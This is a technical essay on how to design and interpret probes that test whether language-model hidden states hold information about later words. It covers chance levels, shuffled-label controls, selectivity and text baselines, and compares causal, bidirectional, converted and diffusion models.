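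If the same target words appear in the training and test sets, a high score at or after the target word is harder to interpret. A probe for subject animacy could learn separately for each of 100 words whether it is animate, as lawyers and turtles are and cars are not, without finding a general animacy feature in the states. To claim that the states contain such a feature, an experimenter should test the probe on target words that were not in its training set. A single test set of 20 words has few independent groups, so it is better to use five splits that each hold out a different 20 of the 100 words.

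Shuffling the labels is a common way to measure chance directly. *Context changes retrieval of prospective outcomes during decision deliberation*, another study of brain recordings, retrained its classifiers on 100 random reorderings of the labels and compared the real scores with the shuffled-label scores. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a similar control with Klafka and Ettinger's sentences, training probes on random labels for the subject animacy task in three models at all five positions. The 15 scores ranged from 48.5% to 53.0%, about what the formula predicts for 1,000 independent items.

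However, shuffling labels sentence by sentence hides the effect of links between words. With fixed pairs, "judge" would be labelled "animate" in some sentences and "inanimate" in others. The probe would have nothing to memorise and would score 50%. The experimenter might then mistake 50% for the chance level on the real labels, where the probe scores 100% by memorising the pairs.

It is safer to shuffle the labels between words, so that "judge" gets a random label but keeps it in every sentence. A probe on an earlier word will still score about 50% if the earlier and later words are independent. If each earlier word always appears with the same later word, the probe will score 100% on the random labels, which shows that the earlier words identify the later ones.

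### Repeated runs, dropped runs and probe size

Miller divides the noise in a score into a part that comes from the choice of test items and a part that changes when the same items are run again. Training a probe 50 times reduces only the second part, because it doesn't add any test sentences.

A logistic regression trained to convergence gives nearly the same probe every time, so 50 runs provide little more information than one. Neural probes start from different random weights and their predictions vary more, so averaging them removes some of the noise. But if they are all trained on the same 4,000 sentences, they will fit some of the same accidental patterns. Error bars based only on the spread between runs can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about new sentences.

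Klafka and Ettinger report in a footnote that training occasionally produced a run at or below chance in a setting where the other runs did well, and that they dropped these runs. This probably didn't affect the scores before the target, since a run at chance doesn't stand out when all the others are at chance too. But it does raise the averages elsewhere. If 45 runs score 95% and five score 50%, dropping the five raises the average from 90.5% to 95%.

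The same habit could create a false result near chance. Suppose the runs scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and an experimenter discards every run below 50% as a failure. The remaining runs average about 51.3%, and with 25 of them the error bar would be small enough to exclude 50%. The rule for dropping a run should therefore depend on its training loss and not on its test score. The experimenter should set the rule in advance, apply it at every position and report how many runs it removed.

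Klafka and Ettinger also tried a smaller probe, with three layers of 20 units, and a larger one, with three layers of 1,024. On the study's longest vectors, which have 1,024 numbers, the small probe has about 21,000 adjustable weights, the main one about a million and the large one over three million. All three could memorise much of a 4,000-sentence training set, yet their results were similar.

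A bigger probe doesn't raise the chance level, because if the state contains no information about the label, nothing memorised from the training sentences will help on new ones. But a bigger probe can find more complicated connections between words. A linear probe might miss the bug in which the object's number depends on the subject and verb together, so a data set could pass the check with a linear probe and fail it with a neural one. The check should therefore use the most powerful probe planned for the study.

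### The same sentences on newer models

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues included all nine data sets in a benchmark of 59 language models, some of them left-to-right models such as Pythia and Llama 2. They combined the scores into broad categories such as syntax and semantics, so the published comparison doesn't show whether the newer models score at chance before the target.

The chance level of macro F1 depends on how an uninformative probe guesses. The F1 score for a label combines precision, the share of the probe's answers with that label that are correct, and recall, the share of items with that label that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across labels. With two balanced labels, a probe that guesses at random gets about 50%, but one that always gives the same answer gets 33%. Anyone who uses macro F1 should calculate both of these baselines before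 comparing a probe's results with chance.

Feng and colleagues report results word by word. They ran four of the tasks on two left-to-right models, Sheared-Llama-1.3B and Llama2-7B. With a neural probe, 16 of the 18 scores at words before the target lie between 49.4% and 54.7%. The other two, one for each model, are both 61.1%. In both cases, the probe reads the first word of the sentence to predict whether the verb also works without an object. The verb tasks have 2,000 test sentences, so the standard error is 1.1 points and 61.1% is about ten standard errors above chance. Feng and colleagues nevertheless mark the score as evidence that the models can't access later words.

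If the first word is always "the", the models can't have anticipated the verb from it. The probe would receive the same state for every sentence and give the same answer every time. Its score would be the share of test sentences with that label, so 61.1% would mean that 1,222 of the 2,000 sentences had it. Or the first word may have varied and happened to go with one kind of verb. Either explanation fits both models getting exactly the same score, and logistic regression also giving 61.1% for both.

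A further control makes it even more likely that the data or the procedure is the cause. Feng and colleagues also ran each word through Sheared-Llama on its own, and the score for the first word fell to 51.1%. Since later words can't affect the first word's state, the two experiments should have given almost the same score if they used the same sentences, labels and split. They therefore probably differed in something other than the model's access to context. The quickest way to find out what would be to count the labels and the distinct first words in each test set.

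## Comparing left-to-right and bidirectional models

Klafka and Ettinger ran their balanced sentences through GPT and two bidirectional models, BERT and ELMo. At words before the target, GPT scored at chance, while the bidirectional models often scored close to 100% because they had access to the later words. The models also differed at and after the target, but the attention mask is only one of several possible causes of those differences.

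### How later words reach an earlier state

BERT has no causal mask, so its hidden state at "questioned" in "The lawyer questioned the judge" can include information from "judge" as early as the first layer.

ELMo has no attention. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built it from LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and carry a running summary along. One stack of LSTMs reads from left to right and learns to predict the next word. A separate stack reads from right to left and learns to predict the previous word. ELMo then joins the two states at each position end to end:

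h(i, l) = [ h_right(i, l) ; h_left(i, l) ]

Here h_right comes from the network that reads left to right, and h_left from the one that reads right to left. Each has 512 numbers, so the joined state has 1,024. At "questioned", h_right depends on "The lawyer questioned" and h_left on "questioned the judge". Everything an ELMo state holds about later words is in h_left, so a probe that reads only h_right should score at chance before the target, as with GPT.

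In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) call ELMo's method a shallow concatenation because neither of its two networks can use both sides of the context. Suppose a probe at "questioned" has to predict whether the subject and object agree in number. A linear probe on ELMo's state can only add a score from the forward half to a score from the backward half. No such sum gives the right answer for all four combinations of singular and plural. BERT can combine information about the two nouns and store the result in a form that a linear probe can read.

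### Why BERT hides words during training

BERT has no causal mask, so its training needs another way to stop the model from copying the token it has to predict. Stopping each position from attending to its own token wouldn't be enough. Suppose the model has to predict "judge" at the fifth position without drawing on the token there. In the first layer, "questioned" attends to "judge" and stores information about it. In the second layer, the fifth position attends to "questioned" and gets that information. Devlin and colleagues say this lets a word indirectly "see itself". ELMo avoids the problem because its two networks never exchange states.

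BERT's training instead removes words from the input. It picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the model to predict the originals from the final states at those positions. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask all of them because the mask token doesn't appear in the texts people later give the model.

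"Mask" has two meanings. An attention mask limits which positions can affect a hidden state, while a mask token replaces a word in the input.

The mask token also allows a control within one bidirectional model. An experimenter can replace the object, such as "judge", with the mask token in every sentence, save the states at "questioned" and train a new probe for the object's animacy. The weights and attention pattern stay the same, but the later word is gone. On balanced sentences, the score should fall to chance.

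### Scores on each side of the target

The table summarises how well Klafka and Ettinger could recover the properties of each noun from the other words in the sentence.

| Property and probed words | BERT | ELMo | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object's number, from earlier words** | strong | strong, except at the subject | chance |
| **Object's animacy, from earlier words** | strong | strong at the verb and second "the", weaker before | chance |
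| **Object's gender, from earlier words** | weaker | weaker | chance |
| **Subject's number and animacy, from later words** | strong, weaker at the object | strong, weaker at the object | nearly perfect |
| **Subject's gender, from later words** | about 75% | strong | nearly perfect |

BERT's 75% for gender is halfway between chance and a perfect score. The score at the subject noun was close to 100%, so the information was present there, but only part of it reached the earlier state in a form the probe could use. An earlier state may therefore not hold every fact about a later word, even when the model has access to that word.

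At words after the subject, a probe could recover the subject's properties from GPT's states almost perfectly. Strangely, it did poorly on the object's properties, even at the object noun. The state at the object "judge" gave more information about the subject "lawyer" than about "judge". Similarly, the subject's animacy was easier to recover from the states at the verb and the object than from the state at the subject.

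For verbs, all three models scored highest on whether the verb can also be used without an object. In the 30-way test of word identity, BERT's scores stayed steady throughout the sentence, while ELMo's scores for the subject dropped sharply at both determiners and at the object. No model came near 100% on this test, so general properties of a neighbouring word were easier to recover than the word itself.

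Klafka and Ettinger then lengthened the sentences to ones like "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". This moves the object from three words after the subject to nine. The overall pattern stayed the same, except that ELMo lost much of its information about the subject's number by the time it reached the object.

The published charts for this test cover only subject properties, and Klafka and Ettinger put the object and verb results in their online repository. The only word before the subject is the first "The", and no extra words come between them. The charts therefore show how well information from earlier words survives over a distance, but not whether a bidirectional state holds information about a word far to its right.

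### What else differed between the models

BERT and GPT are the closest pair. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT, and the two have nearly the same architecture apart from the attention mask. But the training differed too:

| | GPT | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | transformer, 12 layers | transformer, 12 layers | two LSTM stacks, 2 layers each |
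| **Training task** | predict the next token | predict hidden tokens; judge whether two passages are consecutive | predict the next word and the previous word |
| **Training text** | less than BERT | 3.3 billion words | about 30 million sentences |
| **Layer probed** | 12 | 12 | 2 |

The training task could explain GPT's weak scores at the target. In a left-to-right model, the final state at "judge" is used to predict the next token, which doesn't require keeping everything about "judge" itself. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that in small models trained on next-token prediction, information about the current input token fell from layer to layer while information about the output token rose. A probe on the final layer may therefore miss information that was easy to read in lower layers. Klafka and Ettinger also tried the second-to-last layers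 and found the same overall patterns, but those layers are also close to the output.

Klafka and Ettinger suggest instead that a left-to-right architecture may prioritise earlier information. Results from later models are evidence against this as a general rule. When Feng and colleagues ran the same sentences through Sheared-Llama-1.3B and Llama2-7B, probes on the final layer recovered the object's animacy from the object noun with 100% accuracy in both. These models also use a causal mask and learn by next-token prediction, so neither feature necessarily causes the weakness.

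GPT, ELMo and BERT all date from 2018, and many details of their results, including BERT's trouble with gender, may be particular to them. But the chance-level scores before the target follow from the causal mask and the balanced data, so they hold for any left-to-right model, whatever its size or date.

Devlin and colleagues removed some of the differences by training a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data and with the same settings as a bidirectional version. Neither was trained on next-sentence prediction. On SQuAD, where a model must mark the answer to a question in a passage, the left-to-right version scored 77.8 and the bidirectional one 87.9. Adding a bidirectional LSTM to the left-to-right version raised its score to 84.9, which suggests that much of the gap came from missing right-hand context. On SST-2, which asks for one label per sentence, the gap was only half a point.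 The two versions still differ in training task as well as attention mask. Devlin and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights for each test, so the scores don't measure what a probe could read from fixed states.

### Changing the mask on the same weights

A cleaner comparison takes one trained left-to-right model and removes its mask, so that every position can attend to every other. Feng and colleagues did this with Klafka and Ettinger's sentences, using converted models from *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024). After the mask is removed, a short round of training teaches the model to use the new connections. Some tokens are hidden, as in BERT's training, but the model predicts each one from the state one position earlier, because a left-to-right model already makes its predictions there. This training takes 1,000 steps, or about 100 minutes on one processor for a model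 with 7 billion weights.

The results for Sheared-Llama, in per cent, show a large change in both directions:

| | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject's animacy, causal mask** | 54.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| **Subject's animacy, converted** | 97.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 76.6 |
| **Object's animacy, causal mask** | 53.9 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 100.0 |
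| **Object's animacy, converted** | 85.0 | 87.7 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

After conversion, a probe at the first word predicts the object's animacy with 85% accuracy. When Feng and colleagues gave the converted model only that first word, accuracy fell to 50.7%, so the information must come from the rest of the sentence. The 99.5% accuracy at the second "the" is less surprising, since the extra training rewards the model for predicting a word from the state just before it.

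The converted model also became worse at carrying earlier information forward. At "judge", the score for the subject's animacy fell from 94.3% to 76.6%, and a linear probe showed almost the same drop. Feng and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear. A further round of contrastive training, which makes the model's vectors more similar for matching texts and less similar for unrelated ones, mostly or fully reversed the loss, so bidirectional attention doesn't have to cause it. The score at "judge" rose to 95.7% with unsupervised contrastive training and 99.3% with a supervised version. A plausible reason is that this training uses an average over all the token states, which rewards each state for reflecting the whole sentence.

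Llama2-7B followed the same pattern with smaller losses, but that comparison is slightly confounded because Feng and colleagues used the base model with the causal mask and a converted version of the chat model, so the starting weights differed. The Sheared-Llama comparison doesn't have this problem.

Even for Sheared-Llama, the conversion changes two things, the mask and the extra training. Separating them takes four versions of the model:

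1. the original weights with the causal mask
2. the original weights with the mask lifted
3. the mask lifted, followed by the extra training
4. the causal mask kept, with the same extra training

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in the mask, and the training conditions of versions 3 and 4 also differ only in the mask. Feng and colleagues tested versions 1 and 3. Version 2 takes little compute to run, but its results are hard to interpret because the weights were not trained with attention to later words. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed states to label parts of speech, names and phrases, and found that removing the mask without further training greatly lowered most of the scores. A low probe score for version 2 could therefore mean that removing the mask disrupted the states, even though later words could now affect them.

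Mistral-7B was an exception. Its states hardly changed when BehnamGhader and colleagues lifted the mask, and its score for labelling names even rose slightly. They speculate that its developers used some form of bidirectional attention for part of its training. If so, a model's performance with the mask lifted depends on how it was trained, which outsiders may not know.

*LLM2Vec* also includes a direct test for information about later text, which Springer, Kotha and colleagues designed. It uses 35 groups of three sentences with the same beginning. For example, all three might start with "The lawyer questioned the judge". One continues "because she distrusted him", another "since she had no faith in him" and the last "before lunch on Friday". The test averages the states over the shared beginning only. With a causal mask, the three averages are identical. If the first two are more similar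 to each other than to the last, the states must hold information about the endings. Converted Sheared-Llama separated the two kinds of ending clearly, and Mistral did so even without extra training.

*BidirLM* (2026) reports that when a left-to-right model is converted to a bidirectional one, training on hidden tokens is critical for performance on specific tasks, while contrastive training mainly improves general-purpose text vectors. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) compared causal and bidirectional attention in models that process an image as a sequence of patches, using probes to identify what each patch showed. Bidirectional attention raised accuracy at the first patch from 62% to 76%, and at the third from 71% to 79%. The first patch has the most to gain because it has no earlier patches to draw on. A probe can reach 62% there under the causal mask, without access to later patches,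 because the patch itself contains part of the answer.

Removing the causal mask doesn't always produce more useful states. *Causal2Vec* (2025) found that it didn't improve the text vectors from many language models. In *Learn Before Represent* (2026), a model that had learned to compress text from left to right did better when contrastive training kept the mask. These results measure how well the vectors work in applications such as search, and a state can contain more information about later words but still work less well in those applications.

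### Feeding the text twice

An experimenter can also give a left-to-right model access to the whole sentence without changing its weights or its mask. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) put the text in the prompt twice, with an instruction such as one to rewrite the sentence, and used only the states from the second copy. They call the results echo embeddings. When the model reaches "questioned" in the second copy, the prefix already contains "judge" from the first.

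In the test with shared beginnings, the states over the second copy of the beginning were usually more similar when the endings had similar meanings. This doesn't contradict the proof about the causal mask, because although "judge" comes later in the second copy, it has already appeared in the first.

The same design would suit a context probe. An experimenter could train one probe on the first "questioned" and another on the second, both to predict the object's animacy. On balanced sentences, the first probe should score at chance. The second probe's score would show how much information about "judge" the model carries from the first copy of the sentence to an earlier word in the second copy. The "the" just before the second "judge" is a poor place for this test, because a model repeating a sentence can predict the next word by copying it, and the final state there should contain "judge"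 for that reason alone.

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proves that for any L-layer bidirectional transformer of the kind it studies, there is a causal transformer that computes the same final states if the N input tokens are followed by L(N − 1) padding tokens. Each block of padding reproduces one layer of the bidirectional model by attending to the block before it. For five words and 12 layers, that takes 48 padding tokens. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, which doesn't imply that an ordinary trained model will do this when it is given a sentence twice.

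BehnamGhader and colleagues compared repetition with mask conversion on 56 data sets that test how well a vector represents a text. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Causal mask | Mask lifted, no training | Mask lifted, hidden-token training | Text twice, causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sheared-Llama-1.3B** | 35.1 | – | 41.4 | 39.1 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 44.5 | – | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 50.3 |
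| **Llama 3 8B** | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 45.3 |

For the two models with a dash, removing the mask without training lowered the scores on a subset of 15 data sets. Repeating the text helped all four models, which suggests that missing right-hand context may have limited their performance. But repetition also doubles the input length and gives the model a second pass over the earlier words, so the gain may not come only from seeing later ones.

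### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text by starting with mask tokens and filling them in over several steps, usually with bidirectional attention. Words near the end can appear before words near the beginning, so whether a state had access to a later word depends on the step. If "judge" is already in place when the model computes the state at "questioned", a probe may recover it because the model can attend to it, as in BERT. If the position of "judge" still holds a mask token, the state can contain only a prediction of the word. An experimenter has to save the masked positions along with the states to distinguish these cases.

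*Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows how strongly the share of masked tokens can affect a probe. It used LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, on translations in which people had marked errors. Probes read the states at masked positions and predicted whether a translation contained a major error. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen translation with a major error above one without, so chance is 0.5. With 10% of the tokens masked, a linear probe reached 0.659 and a neural probe 0.737. With 90% masked, the scores fell to 0.523 and 0.568. The model had far less of the translation to work with at 90%, so the drop doesn't show how well it anticipates missing text.

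Comparisons between diffusion and left-to-right models have the same weakness as the comparison between BERT and GPT. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's code was correct. Probes on the left-to-right model Qwen3-Coder scored 0.70, nearly as high as those on the diffusion models. Probes on another left-to-right model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0.56, close to their score with shuffled labels. The tasks and training differed between models, so the gaps can't be attributed to the direction of attention. But the Qwen3-Coder result shows that a model doesn't need bidirectional attention to have a readable signal of this kind.

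Some diffusion models start from the weights of a left-to-right model, which allows a closer match. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes a pair that starts from the same weights and differs in architecture only in the attention mask. Training aligns the diffusion model's hidden states with those of a frozen copy of the original. This could complicate a probe comparison, because the original's states contain nothing about later words beyond what the prefix predicts.

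Starting weights can also have a lasting effect without such alignment. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared LLaDA with the left-to-right model Qwen2.5 and with Dream-7B, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5. They measured how much each layer changed the direction of the states, using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in direction. In LLaDA, the similarity between the states before and after each of the first 13 layers was above 0.95. Dream had no such run of layers, and its pattern was close to Qwen2.5's despite its diffusion training. Cosine similarity doesn't show which facts a state contains, and LLaDA differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its training task. Still, the resemblance between Dream and Qwen2.5 is a reason not to treat a converted model as typical of models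 that were bidirectional from the start.

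## Choosing a baseline when earlier text predicts later text

Klafka and Ettinger could use chance as their baseline because the earlier words in their sentences did not predict the later ones. In ordinary text, a probe may beat chance only because earlier words help predict later ones, as when "melted" suggests that its object will be inanimate. To learn more, an experimenter has to compare the probe with a simpler predictor, and what a higher score means depends on which predictor is used.

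### Baselines from weak to strong

| Baseline | What it uses | What a higher probe score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| **Most frequent label** | label counts | an uneven mix of labels |
| **Word frequencies** | how common each token is | a ranking of common tokens |
| **Current word (bigram)** | the token at the probed position | habits of that one word |
| **Prompt length** | the number of tokens so far | a link between length and label |
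| **Text classifier** | the words of the whole prefix | clues in the wording that a simple classifier can find |
| **Untrained network** | the prefix, processed with random weights | clues that need no learned processing |
| **Another model's states** | the prefix, processed by a different trained model | anything that a comparable model makes just as readable |

The order is approximate. For example, a prompt-length baseline does not use the words themselves, and a good text classifier can beat an untrained network. It is safest to run every baseline that applies and compare the probe with the best of them, using the same training and test items.

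If the label is a later token, the most-frequent-label baseline always predicts the most common token. Some studies count a probe as right when the correct token is among its top five predictions, in which case the baseline should predict the five most common tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) took its token frequencies from the model's own completions, which also supplied the probes' targets, and its probes did not clearly beat this frequency baseline at eight tokens ahead. The current-word baseline needs a table built for the look-ahead distance, the number of tokens from the probed position to the target. For a target three tokens ahead, the table should record which tokens tend to come three tokens after a current word such as "melted".

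Prompt length matters mostly when the label describes a whole answer. If long questions tend to be hard, length alone will help predict whether the model answers correctly.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical text classifier. It represents each prompt by how often each word appears, giving less weight to words that most prompts contain (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to these numbers. The probe is also a logistic regression, so the two differ only in their input. Word counts ignore word order, so several text classifiers are worth trying. The strongest one in that study worked with characters.

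How much a hidden state improves prediction over the text alone depends on the property being predicted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the improvement was about three points or less for whether an answer would be correct, but 7.4 points for whether the model would refuse or make something up. An experimenter can also choose test items whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such requests. Probes for the kind of capability each request needed scored 79%, while three text classifiers scored about 62%.

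### Untrained networks and other models

An untrained network has the model's architecture but random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the words, and a probe can exploit that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that linear probes on BERT's states separated positive film reviews from negative ones clearly better than guessing at every layer. But their scores were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

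The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random copies and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained model. If no copy scores that high, 100 copies give p = 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold.

The experimenter also has to decide how much of the network to randomise. In another experiment from the same paper, Pythia-160m kept its trained word vectors but had random layers above them. Linear regressions predicting the latitude and longitude of place names explained about 45% of the variance when they used the word vectors alone, and 38% when they used the output of the random layers. The final layers of the trained model did better than the random ones, so the trained layers had contributed something. This baseline suits probes for later text because it keeps what the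 model has learned about single words and removes what it has learned about combining them.

The strongest baseline in the table uses the states of another trained model that has read the same prefix. If neither model wrote the later text, there is little reason to expect the probed model to have an advantage beyond its general ability. There is more reason to expect one if the probed model wrote the text, because its continuation depends on its particular weights.

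*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied this baseline to probes that predict from a question whether a model will answer it correctly. On full test sets, probes on another model's states mostly did as well as probes on the model's own. But this comparison can hide a real difference, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted the other model's success would be right about the target model about 80% of the time without any information specific to it.

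Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on only the questions where the two models disagreed. The probe on the model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none in mathematics. Part of this advantage may arise because the other model's states carry a signal about that model's own success, which would mislead the probe on these questions.

### Control tasks and selectivity

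A powerful probe might do well because it has memorised labels for particular words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task, which gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe at the verb predicts whether the object will be a person or a thing, in sentences with 5,000 different verbs. For the control task, the experimenter tosses a coin for each verb. "Questioned" might get "thing" in every sentence and "melted" might get "person". These labels follow no pattern, so the probe has to recognise each verb and remember its label. Two probes might then score as follows (the numbers are invented):

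| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 94% | 70% | 24 points |
| **Neural, 1,000 hidden units** | 96% | 95% | 1 point |

The neural probe could have reached 96% by memorising a list of verbs. The linear probe is much worse at memorising, so its 94% probably comes from a feature that many verbs share. With only 100 verbs, the linear probe could probably memorise them too, and selectivity would be low for both probes.

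Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they probed ELMo for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

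Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states. The linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first (26.0), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there had indicated the opposite. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity only as a sign that we can't tell whether the probe used the structure of interest or something spurious.

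The random labels have to match the shortcut the experimenter is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states produced the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this second control.

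A control that gives every item a fresh random label tests much less. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used an attention-based probe to predict a model's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe scored 88%, while an identical probe trained on random labels scored 28%, about chance. The paper concludes that the real probe reads out information rather than computing the answer itself. But if each question gets its own random label, even a probe that computes the answers would score at chance on those labels, so this control can't rule that out.

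### Whether a simple probe is better evidence

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that one should always use the probe that performs best, however complex it is. Their argument starts from the mutual information I(h; F) between the hidden state and the property. It is hard to compute directly, but a probe gives a lower bound:

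I(h; F) ≥ H(F) − L

L is the probe's expected loss in bits, the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. In the earlier example with "witness", the entropy H(F) was one bit and the true information was 0.53 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.8 bits shows that the state holds at least 0.2 bits, and a better probe with a loss of 0.5 bits raises that bound to 0.5. On this view, a weak probe is a worse measuring instrument, and there is no real difference between a probe that has learned the task and one that has found the information in the state.

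Pimentel and colleagues also object to rewarding selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's states yielded more information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors in only five of eleven languages. They yielded more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

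Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, BERT's states together contain exactly as much information about a sentence as the sentence itself, so we would learn only about language from perfect probes. They conclude that research should focus on how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease of extraction.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much information a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can use. It explains the need for this measure with the example of an encrypted document, which keeps all the information about its topic but is useless to a reader without the key. Processing can increase usable information even though it can't increase mutual information. The family of probes is therefore part of the claim, because finding that a linear probe can predict the later word from a hidden state is different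 from finding that some neural network can.

For later text, the question is nearly always how easily a probe can read the information. Simple probes are useful for answering it, but judging probes by simplicity alone can mislead. *Pareto Probing* (2020) found that insisting on simple probes made random vectors look richer in grammatical structure than BERT's states, and it recommends reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe, so a more complicated probe scores better only if its extra accuracy saves more bits than its complexity adds.

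*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) recommends giving the probe the same form as the model component that would use the information. The model predicts the next token from the final state with a linear layer. But later positions read an earlier state through attention, so a probe for information they might use could take the form of attention instead.

Each of these choices still needs a text baseline, because even a highly selective linear probe may detect only a fact about the current word.

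### Measuring what the state adds

Most studies subtract the baseline's score from the probe's, which can mislead when the two succeed on different items. Suppose there are two equally common labels. In 800 of 1,000 sentences the current word determines the label, and in the other 200 only the wider context does. The current-word baseline gets the 800 right and guesses on the other 200, getting half of them right, for a score of 90%. A probe on a hidden state that holds only the contextual information gets those 200 right and guesses on the 800, getting 400 right, for a score of 60%. Subtraction gives −30 points, even though the hidden state contains the information the baseline lacks.

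Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline's input joined to the hidden state and another on the baseline's input alone. In the example, if the joint probe can tell the two kinds of sentence apart, it could reach 100%, in which case the state adds 10 points. This gain is compatible with the proof that the state adds nothing to the full prefix, because the baseline uses only part of the prefix and the probe can use only some of the information in it.

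A probe's wide margin over word counts can shrink considerably against a better baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a language model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to a shortcut. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11 AUROC, but a fitted measure of the language model's uncertainty came within 0.033 of the probe. Adding hidden states to a model that combined the other predictors raised its AUROC only from 0.705 to 0.772, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

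### A worked case: the path not chosen

Sion asked whether a model's hidden state just before it makes a choice holds information about the option it will reject. Each prompt described a small maze as a list of rules. Actions A and B each started a separate path through arbitrarily named states to a reward, and the model, Gemma-4-31B, answered with one letter. The probe had to pick out the second state on the path the model didn't choose from six candidates, three from each path.

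Sion had already discarded an easier target, the last state on the rejected path. In all 300 pilot mazes, that state had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a predictor could have found it by reading one number.

The mazes came in pairs with different rejected paths, and a predictor scored only if it was right in both. For independent guesses, chance is 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.028. Sion fixed the probe, four baselines and the criterion for success in advance, then ran the test once on 293 new pairs:

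| Predictor | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| **Probe on the hidden state** | 0.020 |
| **Probe on the average of the prompt's word vectors** | 0.000 |
| **Probe trained on permuted targets** | 0.020 |
| **Seven text features and the model's choice** | 0.195 |
| **Probes for four other states, then elimination** | about 0.020 |

The probe had to beat all four baselines but beat only one, the average of the word vectors. That win meant little because the probe scored at about chance. The margin was statistically clear because the baseline never got a pair right. The predictor that used text features and the model's choice scored nearly ten times as high as the probe, even though it didn't trace any path.

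The probe compared the hidden state with a fixed vector for each candidate's name. Follow-up experiments on development data showed that it couldn't reliably identify even states given explicitly in the prompt. Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with the model's hidden states at the places where the names appear in the prompt. The new probe got both answers right in 68.8% of pairs.

But only two states in each maze are two steps from the start, one on each path. A predictor that identifies the one on the chosen path can find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, so the probe's score of 0.688 was not evidence of information specific to the rejected path. A larger sample would not have helped, because this task can't distinguish a probe that reads such information from one that works by elimination.

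### Paired worlds and the bound of 0.5

In the repaired design, the rejected path splits into two continuations, X and Y. In one world X leads to a reward and Y to a dead end, and in the paired world it is the other way round. The probe has to predict which continuation leads to the reward. The model's choice, the names and the number of times each name appears are the same in both worlds.

In Sion's late condition, the rules that differ between the two worlds come after the places where the probe reads the states for X and Y. The causal mask therefore makes those states identical in both, and Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit.

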